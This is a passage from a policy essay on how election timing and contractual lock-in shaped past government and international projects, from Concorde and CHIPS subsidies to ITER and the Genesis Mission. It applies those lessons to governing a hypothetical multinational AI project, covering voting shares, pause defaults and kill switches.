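| Final cost to Britain | About £880 million | £178 million |
| Aircraft that entered service | 14 | None |

Britain also canceled its order for F-111s in 1968. The two cancellations cost £191.5 million, according to figures in Hansard (1975), and Britain received neither aircraft. The F-111 accounted for only £13.5 million of that. A minister explained in Hansard (1969) that the F-111 contract included a standard clause on termination charges and that the US Air Force took over some of the material. Canceling TSR-2 also made Concorde more expensive, because Concorde used a version of the same engine and its program then had to pay the whole cost of developing it.

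The evidence that the Conservatives left out an exit clause to trap Labour is hearsay. Peter Jay, who chaired the seminar, had heard that Julian Amery, the minister who signed the treaty, used to say so in private. Christopher Benjamin, who had been Amery's private secretary, doubted it. He recalled Amery's predecessor, Peter Thorneycroft, saying that a government could not begin such a large project with France by assuming it would stop. Eileen Denza, a government lawyer, had heard that the British wanted to prevent the French from backing out.

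The treaty may also have been easier to leave than ministers believed. Jenkins later heard strong hints that France would have given way if Britain had persisted, and thought a private approach could have ended the project. History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019) reports that by 1969 the attorney general saw only a "fifty-fifty chance" that leaving would bring "unacceptable costs". But by then Concorde had gained other protection, because Tony Benn, the minister responsible for it, represented Bristol, where many of its builders worked.

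Ministers considered canceling Concorde every three to six months for about a decade. In early 1974, British and French officials jointly concluded that it was not commercially viable, but that July the two governments agreed to complete 16 aircraft. The frequent reviews were of little use because ministers thought the consequences of canceling were unacceptable.

Owen's account contains no sign that this commitment weakened Concorde's safety checks. Test crews flew Concorde for about 5,500 hours before and during its introduction, compared with less than 1,500 for the Boeing 747. People involved said, however, that rivalry with a planned American supersonic airliner led to some hasty early decisions.

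### Rules issued after an election

British governments usually leave office within a day or two of losing an election, so they have to make any late commitments before the vote. An outgoing American president stays in office for about eleven weeks after the election. Regulations that agencies finish in those weeks are called midnight rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Midnight Regulations* reports a surge in these rules at every change of president since Jimmy Carter handed over to Ronald Reagan, whichever party was leaving.

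The White House office that reviews important regulations finished an average of 43 reviews a month from January to May 2020 and 58 a month from June to October, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump's Raucous Midnight*. It then finished 56 in November, 84 in December and 71 in the first 19 days of January, just before Trump's first term ended. The average from November 1 to January 19 was about 80 a month, almost 90 percent above the rate in early 2020 and almost 40 percent above the rate just before the election.

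The earlier increase may have been a response to the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress pass a resolution to cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration. In 2020 this applied to rules published from August 21 onward, so agencies had a reason to finish before then. American Action Forum (2016) suggested the same explanation for a burst of rules in May 2016. A law that makes late decisions easier to reverse can therefore lead agencies to rush some of them out earlier.

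The handover accounts for only part of the surge. The Mercatus Center's *Potential Midnight Regulations* reports that output also rises after a president wins re-election, though by much less. American Action Forum counted the rules with large economic effects that the White House cleared in November of four election years. There were 11 in 2000, 16 in 2008 and 14 in 2016, all before a handover, and 10 in 2012, when Obama had just won a second term. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate. The White House may also have held back some of the rules it cleared in late 2012 until after the vote.

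Mercatus also reports that agencies' analysis gets worse during the surge and that White House review becomes weaker. This matters more for AI than the number of rules does, because it suggests that a political deadline can weaken oversight as well as rush decisions. Mercatus generally favors less regulation and has a reason to stress bad rules, but the effect is plausible. If the same reviewers handle 84 rules in a month instead of 43, they have about half as much time for each. An AI project's safety staff would face the same problem if a departing president wanted several approvals before January 20.

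### Chip subsidies in Biden's last months

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States. The Commerce Department did not make its first award until September 2024, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). By the end of January 2025 it had made awards for 38 projects.

The 2024 election gave officials a reason to allocate the CHIPS Act money quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump had criticized the subsidies, saying tariffs would have worked instead. It also reported that the Republican speaker of the House had said his party would probably try to repeal the law, though he later took the remark back. In November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she was trying to allocate all the money before Biden left office, according to the science policy organization SSTI.

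Some later awards moved quickly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC signed preliminary terms on April 8, 2024, according to the National Governors Association's *CHIPS and Science Act*, and received its final award about seven months later, after the election. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced final awards to companies whose preliminary terms dated only from October and November. The shorter interval does not prove that officials checked these projects less carefully, because TSMC's award was the largest in the program and officials had gained experience by January.

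Most of the awards survived the change of president, although by July 2025 the government had paid only $6 billion of the $30.9 billion it had awarded in direct funding. Companies pay for construction themselves, and the government reimburses them as they reach agreed milestones. The awards covered a median of 14 percent of a project's expected cost, so companies had committed much more of their own money. The projects were also spread over 19 states, though almost three quarters of the funding went to Arizona, New York and Texas.

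Trump also wanted more chip factories in the United States, even though he disliked the subsidies. His administration made awards for two more projects in June 2025. In August it amended the agreement covering Intel's six projects, so a signed award did not prevent a new government from changing the terms. The awards might have lasted even if they had not been rushed, and their survival does not show which form of protection mattered most.

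### Two AI policies from Biden's last week

On January 15, 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of some closed models, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the text remained in the regulations for a time. Even so, the instruction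 to officials was enough to make the rule ineffective. No company had built a factory or hired workers because of the rule, and nobody was owed compensation when it ended.

Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025, directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for large AI data centers, whose developers would have to supply enough clean power to run them. Trump revoked it on July 23 in Executive Order 14318, which also offered federal land for data centers but dropped the clean power condition. A future president could likewise continue an AI project but drop its safety requirements.

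### Edinburgh's supercomputer

In October 2023, Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* describes a plan to install the first part in 2025. The machine would go into a new £31 million wing of the University of Edinburgh's computing center, built with money from a separate regional program, according to Data-Driven Innovation's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*.

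Labour won the election in July 2024 and shelved the £800 million Edinburgh exascale supercomputer on August 2. DCD's *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding* reported that the new government blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". DIGIT reported that unnamed officials gave the Financial Times a different reason, that the project made "little strategic sense". Both reasons may be true. The Conservatives had been able to claim credit for the computer while spending very little on it, which also made it easy to cancel. The completed wing represented about 4 percent of the planned spending, and Labour could avoid nearly all the rest by stopping.

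In June 2025, after lobbying by the university, the government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) called the decision a reversal. The university was an obvious choice because it still had the building, a large power supply and experienced staff. These assets had not prevented the cancellation, but they made it easier to restart the project.

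The interruption still delayed the project. According to the newsletter of the university's computing center, EPCC (2026), builders are enlarging the computer room to supply 30 megawatts instead of 6, and the service should begin in early 2028. The existing national machine was due to close in November 2026, which leaves a gap of more than a year. The cancellation lasted only ten months, so it does not account for the whole delay. One benefit, according to the center's director, was that researchers had more time to adapt their software to the new kind of machine.

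Labour can now claim the supercomputer as its own achievement. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a steel beam at the site in September 2026 (EPCC, *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026).

### What an AI project would leave behind

Canceling a government AI project would not necessarily make AI development slower or safer. The canceled TSR-2 program left Britain with no usable aircraft, but a canceled AI project could leave a finished model that cost billions to train and comparatively little to run. A new government might keep using the model but dismiss the researchers, who best understood its faults, to save money. It might also sell the data centers to companies that would train new models there with fewer safeguards.

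Rushing a decision before a handover would be most dangerous if it can't be reversed. The Trump administration could drop the export rule with one announcement, but no government could recall a model's weights once people around the world had copied them. Congress could forbid a project from publishing weights or approving a major new system between an election and the inauguration. The history of midnight rules suggests that some of the rush would then move to the months before the election.

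Lock-in could make a pause harder even if nobody wanted to cancel the project. Suppose a government buys $50 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years. Leaving them idle for six months would waste $5 billion. The project could reduce that loss by using the chips for safety research or to run older models, but officials would still have to explain the delay. Contracts could also discourage a pause. Under the CHIPS program, the government can take back money from companies that miss target dates for starting or completing projects. A similar term in an AI contract would penalize a developer for pausing unless the contract made an exception.

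On the other hand, a project with no protection might also be reluctant to pause. If its managers feared that a hostile government would use a halt as an excuse to cancel the work, they would have a reason to play down a warning. With secure funding, they could report a problem and keep their safety staff while they fixed it. NASA was in roughly that position after the Apollo fire, when it halted crewed flights without losing the Moon program.

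Concorde's later history suggests a way to commit to a program without committing to use what it produces. After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, regulators suspended the aircraft's airworthiness certificates and both airlines stopped flying it. The 1962 treaty obliged the two governments to build Concorde but gave them no right to keep an unsafe aircraft in the air. An AI project could similarly guarantee money for staff, buildings and safety research while leaving each training run and release subject to separate approval. It would need contracts under which suppliers are paid during a pause and excused for deadlines they miss because of it. However, the regulators grounded Concorde only after a fatal crash, and they did not work for the program that built it.

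## Joint programs whose members vote at different times

Britain kept paying for Concorde partly because it feared losing a court case against France. A joint AI project would bind more governments, and their different election dates might make it steadier. If one leader wanted to rush a release before a vote, partners with years left in office could object. But each extra member also adds elections, which bring more delays, demands for favors and chances to leave. Whether the members' electoral pressures cancel out or add up depends mostly on how many members have to agree to a decision, and on what the project does until they agree.

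### EU laws before national elections

The most detailed statistics come from the European Union, where ministers from every member country negotiate laws in the Council. In *Negotiating under political uncertainty*, Kleine and Minaudier (2019) followed 14,396 proposals introduced between 1976 and 2006 and estimated how the daily chance of adopting a pending proposal changed in the 60 days before a national election. They counted an election as close if the two largest parties finished less than five percentage points apart, and treated Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain as large states.

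| Election in the next 60 days | New proposal | Proposal 100 days old | Proposal 500 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, large state | 59% lower | 36% lower | 25% lower |
| Close, small state | 33% lower | 7% lower | No clear effect |
| Not close, large state | 28% lower | 15% lower | 10% lower |
| Not close, small state | 25% lower | 19% lower | 17% lower |

The 59 percent figure applies only to a brand-new proposal. The median proposal took 118 days, so the middle column is closer to the usual case. The effect also varied between countries. Close German elections reduced the chance of adoption by about 68 percent, and the one close British election reduced it by about 38 percent. Close Dutch elections had no clear effect.

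Kleine and Minaudier think a government facing a close election avoids taking positions in Brussels that might contradict its campaign at home. Their data fit that explanation but do not rule out others. For example, partners may be waiting to see whether the next government is easier to deal with.

Their estimate of the delay looks too high. They calculate that elections may have delayed EU laws by a total of more than 6,000 years, or almost 18 months per affected proposal, but the slowdown they measured before each election lasted only 60 days.

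Almost all the proposals eventually became law, so the study measures only how fast they passed. It also found no sign that governments hurried agreements through before a close election to bind their opponents. A government acting alone can do this, as the Biden administration tried to with its chip subsidies, but in the Council it needs other countries to agree.

The EU has so many members that one of them holds a national election every three months on average, according to Mallard (2018). According to an earlier workshop report, *European Election Day* (Mallard 2017), the Council therefore always contains one or two "lame ducks", ministers who may soon be out of office. Most workshop participants liked the idea of holding national elections at the same time. One objected that the whole Council might then stop working for six months before the shared date and be unable to handle a crisis.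 That participant preferred to have three groups of countries vote at different times.

In *Optimum Electoral Areas*, Sapir and Sekkat (1995) used economic models to study when countries gain from holding elections at the same time. They found the case for doing so strongest when each country's policies greatly benefit the others and when the same shocks hit them all. A warning about a dangerous AI system would be such a shock, but it could come at any time, so having every leader campaign at once would be a serious weakness.

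### Favors for a partner facing voters

An approaching election can also give a government bargaining power. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* (Rickard and Caraway, 2014) examines the conditions the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attached to its loans. When a democratic government negotiated a loan within six months of an election, the IMF demanded milder labor market reforms. The demands were tougher the further away the election was.

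Refusing such a favor can backfire. Rickard (2015) argued in *Greece's creditors are paying the price for not relaxing their conditions* that lenders helped the anti-austerity party Syriza win the Greek election of January 2015 by refusing to relax their conditions, and then found a compromise much harder to reach. Syriza might have won anyway, since Greece had been in a deep depression for years.

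EU governments seem to do each other similar favors. Schneider (2013), in *Domestic Elections and Distributional Bargaining in the European Union*, found that members tended to get more from annual budget negotiations before their own elections. Schneider (2018), in *The EU Budget*, found the same pattern in data from 1970 to 2013. Other members may agree because they expect the same help before their own elections.

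In *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Sahuguet and Conconi (2005) modeled two countries that both do well if they cooperate but are each tempted to cheat. Their leaders' terms end at different times. The prospect of re-election can help keep these leaders cooperating, and full cooperation breaks down if they cannot run again. But if voters judge leaders mainly on recent performance, the leaders collude to get re-elected, and term limits may then help. In an AI project, leaders might trade favors such as a new data center, an early announcement or a softer safety condition. Staggered elections would be a poor safeguard if each government approved its partners' risky announcements in return for approval of its own.

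Foreign governments may also care who wins a partner's election. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, show in a formal model that the terms a country offers before the vote can influence the campaign. A government that feared a reckless challenger might therefore give the incumbent an agreement to present to voters as a success.

### Signing costly treaties after the vote

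Agreeing to a pause would resemble joining an environmental treaty, because the burdens would come early and the benefits would be hard to see. Cazals and Sauquet (2013), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, examined when 98 countries ratified 48 such treaties between 1976 and 1999. OECD countries ratified at a 31 percent higher rate six to twelve months after an election than at other times. Developing countries ratified at a 36 percent higher rate in the six months before an election. Cazals and Sauquet suggest that developing countries faced lighter obligations and could expect aid or goodwill in return, so their leaders could boast about ratifying.

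The result for rich countries is fragile. When the two economists treated the year after an election as a single period, the increase was not statistically significant. It appeared only when they split the year in half, a sensible choice because new governments need time to get organized. The published version, *How do elections affect international cooperation?*, used 41 treaties and still reported a substantial cycle.

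Unstable politics may even encourage countries to sign treaties. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, by Harstad and Kessler, models politicians who want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to consume more while they hold office. In the model, this temptation leads more countries to join a treaty, especially where politics is unstable and polarized. A leader who expected a careless successor could have the same reason to put an AI pause rule into a treaty.

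### CERN and the European Space Agency

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bases each member's contribution on its national income. A government that wants to pay less in a given year must either persuade the other members to spend less or leave CERN.

On May 7, 2009, Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would withdraw from CERN after half a century of membership. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) reported that CERN took 70 percent of the ministry's money for international cooperation in the natural sciences. Austrian scientists started a petition, which more than 30,000 people signed, according to CERN Bulletin's *The voice of Austrians at CERN*. The chancellor, Werner Faymann, overruled Hahn on May 18, Banks (2009) reported in *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*.

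The dates do not suggest that Hahn made the cut to please voters. Austria had last held a national election in September 2008, and the next was not due until 2013. A minister looking for unpopular savings would choose such a moment, but Hahn's budget problem is enough to explain the decision. Austrians voted for the European Parliament three weeks after the reversal. The upcoming vote may have made Faymann more sensitive to the protest, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

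Slow procedures also helped CERN. The government, parliament and president still had to approve the withdrawal, which would have taken effect only at the end of 2010, according to Physics World's *Austrian physicists protest at CERN pull-out*. The delay gave opponents time to organize and allowed Faymann to change course before Austria had lost anything.

The European Space Agency (ESA) gives its members more choice. All members pay for its science program according to national income, but each decides whether to join optional programs, such as rockets and exploration, and how much to pay. Ministers make these pledges at meetings held roughly every three years. The money lasts through several national elections, but a new government may have to make a large funding decision almost at once. Giorgia Meloni became Italy's prime minister a month before the November 2022 meeting, where Italy pledged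 about €3.1 billion, up from about €2.3 billion in 2019.

Optional programs let the other members continue when one loses interest. Britain declined to join the Ariane 5 rocket program in 1987, and other members built the rocket anyway. This arrangement would be dangerous for training frontier AI, because the most cautious governments would be the most likely to opt out, and those that stayed would find it easier to agree to take risks.

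ESA lets any participant leave an optional program if its cost rises more than 20 percent above the original budget. A similar rule could be useful in an AI treaty, letting members stop paying for training, without penalty, after a failed safety test.

### ITER and the space station

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor now under construction in France, lost a large partner after an election changed control of the US Congress. The United States, Europe, Japan and Russia began detailed design work in 1992. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, promising to cut the deficit, and the next fusion research budget was about a third smaller. When the design agreement ran out in 1998, the other partners extended it, but Congress refused to keep paying. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin.

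The change of party in 1994 and the reactor's estimated cost of about $10 billion explain Congress's decision to leave ITER better than electoral timing does. Congress made the decision in a midterm election year, but few voters cared about fusion. The remaining partners continued without the United States and redesigned ITER to cost about half as much. An AI project might likewise continue after a member left in protest, and the departing government would lose its say over safety.

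The treaty that ITER's members signed in 2006 made leaving much harder. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, and one that withdrew later would still owe its share of the construction costs. Europe, as the host, could not withdraw at all. But although the treaty obliged members to pay, it could not make their legislatures approve the money on time. In December 2007, two months after it came into force, the US Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the president had requested for ITER.

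Foreign partners may have helped to save the International Space Station. On June 23, 1993, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to cancel it. The 1992 election had brought in 110 new members, many of whom had promised to reduce the deficit. Europe, Japan and Canada had signed an agreement in 1988 to take part in the station and were already spending money on their contributions. Supporters could argue that canceling it would break a promise to allies.

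The next day, the House voted 280 to 150 to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that had attracted little foreign money. The comparison suggests that foreign partners helped save the space station, but the station also had contractors in far more states. Because it survived by one vote, almost any reason for supporting it can look decisive.

Russia joined the station program later in 1993, and the Clinton administration could now argue that the station would keep Russian rocket engineers busy on peaceful work. In June 1994 the House supported the station by 278 to 155. Russia's entry does not fully explain the vote, because NASA had also redesigned the station to cost less and the White House had lobbied harder. Still, each new partner gave Congress another reason not to cancel. A president who wanted to pause a joint AI project might likewise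 hear that stopping would let down America's allies.

### An election calendar for nine founders

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Australia and New Zealand normally elect a government every three years, and Britain and South Korea every five. The other five countries do so every four years, counting only presidential elections in the United States. The average number of elections a year is therefore

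2/3 + 5/4 + 2/5 ≈ 2.3

or about one every five months. If the dates were unrelated, at least one founder would be within a year of an election 93 percent of the time, within six months 71 percent of the time and within 60 days 32 percent of the time. Early elections would raise all three figures. Almost half the elections that Kleine and Minaudier studied came early.

How often elections would hold up a decision depends on whose agreement it needs, so these figures do not show it. The table gives the share of the time a controversial decision would be stuck if every founder refused to agree to one in the six months before its own election.

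| Who has to agree | Elections at unrelated times | All elections on the same day every four years |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Any six of the nine founders | about 2% | 12.5% |
| The United States and any five others | about 14% | 12.5% |
| All nine founders | about 71% | 12.5% |

If any six of the nine founders can make a decision, staggered elections would rarely hold it up, because four founders would seldom be campaigning at once. If all nine must agree, a campaign in any one country could delay a decision. If the United States has a veto, the US electoral calendar matters much more than any other member's.

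Real elections are less evenly spread than this. Germany, Canada, Australia, South Korea and the Netherlands all voted in 2025, and every election except Australia's was early. At the start of that February, four of the nine founders were within six months of a vote, enough to block a decision that needed six founders' approval. Nobody could have planned the project's schedule around those dates, because most of the governments did not yet know them.

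### What the voting shares would mean

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent of the shares between them. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. On these decisions, a president facing re-election would have nearly the same freedom as in a purely American project.

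Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves that condition out.

The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds threshold. If the eight held equal shares, losing any one of them would reduce the total to about 65 percent, so every founder would have a veto unless countries outside the founding group made up the difference.

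But companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares, which would carry no votes. If the project left those shares out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or about 67.5 percent. It could then pass the two-thirds test by itself, and only the six-founder condition would restrain it. Whether Australia's election affected a major decision could therefore depend on how the project counted shares.

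### Continuing or pausing by default

Forethought's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. It does not include starting or halting a training run, so a simple majority, in practice the United States, would apparently decide that. The project would also follow a safety policy, which would need two thirds of the votes to be adopted. That policy could set conditions for a pause, but someone would still have to judge whether a model had met them.

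If members cannot agree on deployment because one of them is in the middle of a campaign, the model stays in the laboratory, which is the cautious outcome. The effect of delay on training depends on what the project does by default. Suppose engineers report a worrying test result in September of an American election year, and the president puts off a decision until after the vote. The delay is in effect a decision to continue if the project trains until someone orders a halt, but it produces a pause if training stops at each safety gate until members vote to resume.

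Making the pause automatic would make the slowness that Kleine and Minaudier found a safeguard. But if all nine founders had to agree to resume, the project would be unable to restart 71 percent of the time, given the six-month hesitation assumed above. Its members would soon look for ways around the rule, or leave. Letting any six founders restart the project would avoid most of that delay, but the United States would have to give up its veto over resuming.

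MacAskill's security measures might change the default without a vote. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, and members could decrypt a model's weights only if two thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. But if one founder could use the switches alone, a prime minister facing an election could halt the work for fear of an accident before the vote, or threaten to halt it unless the partners promised a new data center in time for the campaign.

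## Targets and announcements in today's government AI programs

The joint project that MacAskill describes is hypothetical, but several governments run their own AI programs and have published dates by which they expect results. Those dates give some idea of how leaders might time promises about a larger project.

Official documents are good evidence of what a government planned and when it acted, but poor evidence of why, because an official who chose a date to suit a campaign would be unlikely to admit it in a press release. Readers can still compare the dates with the political calendar, look at what officials counted as success, and ask whether a simpler explanation fits equally well.

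### The Genesis Mission's deadlines

The main American program is the Genesis Mission, through which the Department of Energy hopes to speed up scientific research with AI. Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's and described a race for "global technology dominance." The order required the department to build a platform connecting government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and set deadlines for most of the department's tasks.

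| Due | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (day 60) | Send the president's science adviser at least 20 scientific challenges | The department had published 26 by February 13 |
| February 22 (day 90) | Identify available computing power | Program director said in February that teams were on track |
| March 24 (day 120) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | Program director said in February that teams were on track |
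| July 22 (day 240) | Review laboratories where AI could direct experiments | Unclear |
| August 21 (day 270) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | The department showed a video of the platform on July 22 |
| November 24 (one year) | Report to the president | The department published a fact sheet that day |

The department seems to have kept roughly to this schedule, but outsiders can't confirm most of it. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) covered the list of challenges in February, but the list may have reached the science adviser on time and become public later. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) attributes the claim that teams were on track to Darío Gil, the program's director.

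The Energy Department demonstrated its Genesis Mission platform 30 days early, at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience watched a pre-recorded video after several delays, and that some people were disappointed. It is unclear whether the video met the order's standard of a working first version for at least one challenge. That standard was also hard to fail, because the order only required the energy secretary to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if there was money for it.

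Every task in the order except the yearly report was due before the midterms of November 3, 2026. This is weak evidence of motive, because Trump signed the order 344 days before the vote and any deadline shorter than that would have fallen before the election. The report was due three weeks after the election, though a White House thinking mainly about the midterms could have asked for it in October.

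The program still put its staff under pressure. FedScoop reported that Gil told a House hearing "every week matters" and met weekly with the directors of the 17 national laboratories. In July it described tight timelines and high pressure at the department. A manager can create such pressure in any year, whether or not there is an election.

### Doubling research productivity

Officials usually say the Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, a goal that does not appear in the order. Gil applied it to the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine," according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Doubling in ten years requires steady growth of about 7.2 percent a year. At that rate, productivity would have risen by only about 24 percent when Trump leaves office in January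 2029.

A president who cared only about the next election would have little need for a target due around 2035, but announcing one carries little political risk because nobody can show before the election that the government has missed it. Even in 2035, the target would be hard to check without an agreed measure of research productivity, and the department was still working out its measures of success at the time of the House hearing. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that Congress should require clear, concrete goals and then support the program.

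Gil named some nearer goals, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026): quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. In September 2026 the Department of Energy started a $215 million effort to meet the quantum goal, according to the latest news on its program page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

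The 2028 quantum target falls in a presidential election year, the last full year of Trump's term. It is also close to the target set by IBM, where Gil used to run research. IBM plans to build a large error-corrected quantum computer by 2029. The political calendar may have led the government to choose 2028 over 2029, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### Applications from all 50 states

On July 22 the Department of Energy announced the first 278 research projects it had selected. In a subheading of *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), it described them as coming from a "historic RFA response spanning all 50 states." An RFA is a request for applications, so the 50 states were those of the applicants, though a quick reader could easily think every state had won something. The department counted the winning institutions by type,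 including 142 universities and 157 companies, but did not say how many states they came from. It also warned that selection did not commit it to pay for a project.

Congress was probably a more important audience for that subheading than voters were. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the number of strong proposals pointed to "even greater opportunities for future investment." The department had chosen fewer than 6 percent of more than 5,000 submissions, so disappointed applicants had a reason to ask their senators for a bigger program.

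The White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies the same day. The total included datasets and research facilities as well as funding, so it did not measure new spending. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said of the project's benefits for travelers, "it's all thanks to President Trump's leadership." Duffy may have hoped to reach voters with this praise, but he could be more certain that it would please Trump, his superior.

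Other parts of the announcement seem more likely to appeal to voters, such as the new challenges to cure childhood cancer and make electricity cheaper and more reliable. Voters had complained about data centers, so officials had good reason to present AI as a way to lower electricity prices.

### "Super Intelligence" in October

FedScoop reported in July that the department expected to announce its larger, second-phase awards by mid-September. The department announced 12 of them, worth $159 million, on October 8, 26 days before the midterms. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that it also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. The delay brought the good news closer to the vote, but research agencies often announce awards a few weeks late, and a new fiscal year had begun on October 1.

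In July the Department of Energy had written about "AI," but its October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), used "Super Intelligence (SI)," Trump's preferred term. The research itself had not changed. Several project titles still contained "AI," while the department's descriptions of the same projects used "SI."

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. The department applied it to tools for designing microchips and extracting rare earth metals. This could mislead voters about how advanced and how dangerous the government's systems are. A president who promises superintelligence and delivers a chip design tool claims credit for something that does not exist, and may also frighten people who take the name literally.

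Four days before those awards, Trump had announced the "Super Intelligence Force," a group to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave it the aims of keeping America ahead and protecting the interests of all Americans. The week before the announcement, he had met the heads of AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

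Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the task force had 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's responsibility for them. Voters could see before the midterms that Trump was doing something, but would not learn until afterwards what he meant to do. This timing suits a president who wants credit for acting without a fight over the details. The timing would be the same if he had responded promptly to September's calls for a slowdown and given officials four months, a normal period for such a report.

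Trump's statements on AI guardrails went back and forth. In mid-September he dismissed the calls for guardrails as a conspiracy, but within three weeks he announced the accord and the task force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, after the election, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

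Trump's remarks only loosely fit the pattern that would suggest the election mattered, which is a softer tone before the vote and a harder one after it. He mentioned both risk and rivalry in November, and he was speaking to different audiences. Public worry about the pace of AI gave him an electoral reason to sound more cautious that fall. The promises he made before the vote were voluntary or preliminary and did not require anyone to pause.

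### The dispute over money

The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published on the program's first anniversary, lists 297 projects at 369 institutions, 33 challenges, 20 participating agencies, $2.5 billion in computing and other resources from partners, and a new supercomputer called Lux. These headline figures measure what has gone into the program rather than its scientific results, which is not surprising because most research teams had only just started work.

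Congress was less enthusiastic about the Genesis Mission than the Department of Energy was. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order could assign tasks but not supply new money or legal authority. For fiscal year 2027, Trump asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing. He also asked to cut the department's Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion.

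The House bill gave the new AI and quantum office no funding and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Senate appropriators proposed about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. That is about 39 percent of what Trump wanted for the AI and quantum office. Republicans controlled both chambers, so even a president whose party controls Congress may be unable to speed up a program as much as he would like.

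Trump's request looks somewhat like the pre-election shift to visible spending in Rogoff's model. The science journalist Adrian Cho reported that scientists had worried since late 2025 that the department would carve the new office out of the Office of Science. Trump also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

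A better explanation for the cuts may be that the administration protected subjects it valued and cut those it didn't, as it might have done in any year. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the request would end funding for atmospheric system research but cut advanced scientific computing by only 1 percent, though both are long-term research with little appeal to voters.

Gil wants to protect the program from future elections. In June he said it needed more money and a bipartisan law to survive, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In November he told Wilkinson that Genesis was "a decade-long endeavor" and could not reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. The department's temporary funding was due to expire on December 11, 2026. If lawmakers extended it into the new year instead of agreeing on a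 budget, the Democratic majorities elected in November would help decide how much Genesis received.

### Dated targets in other countries

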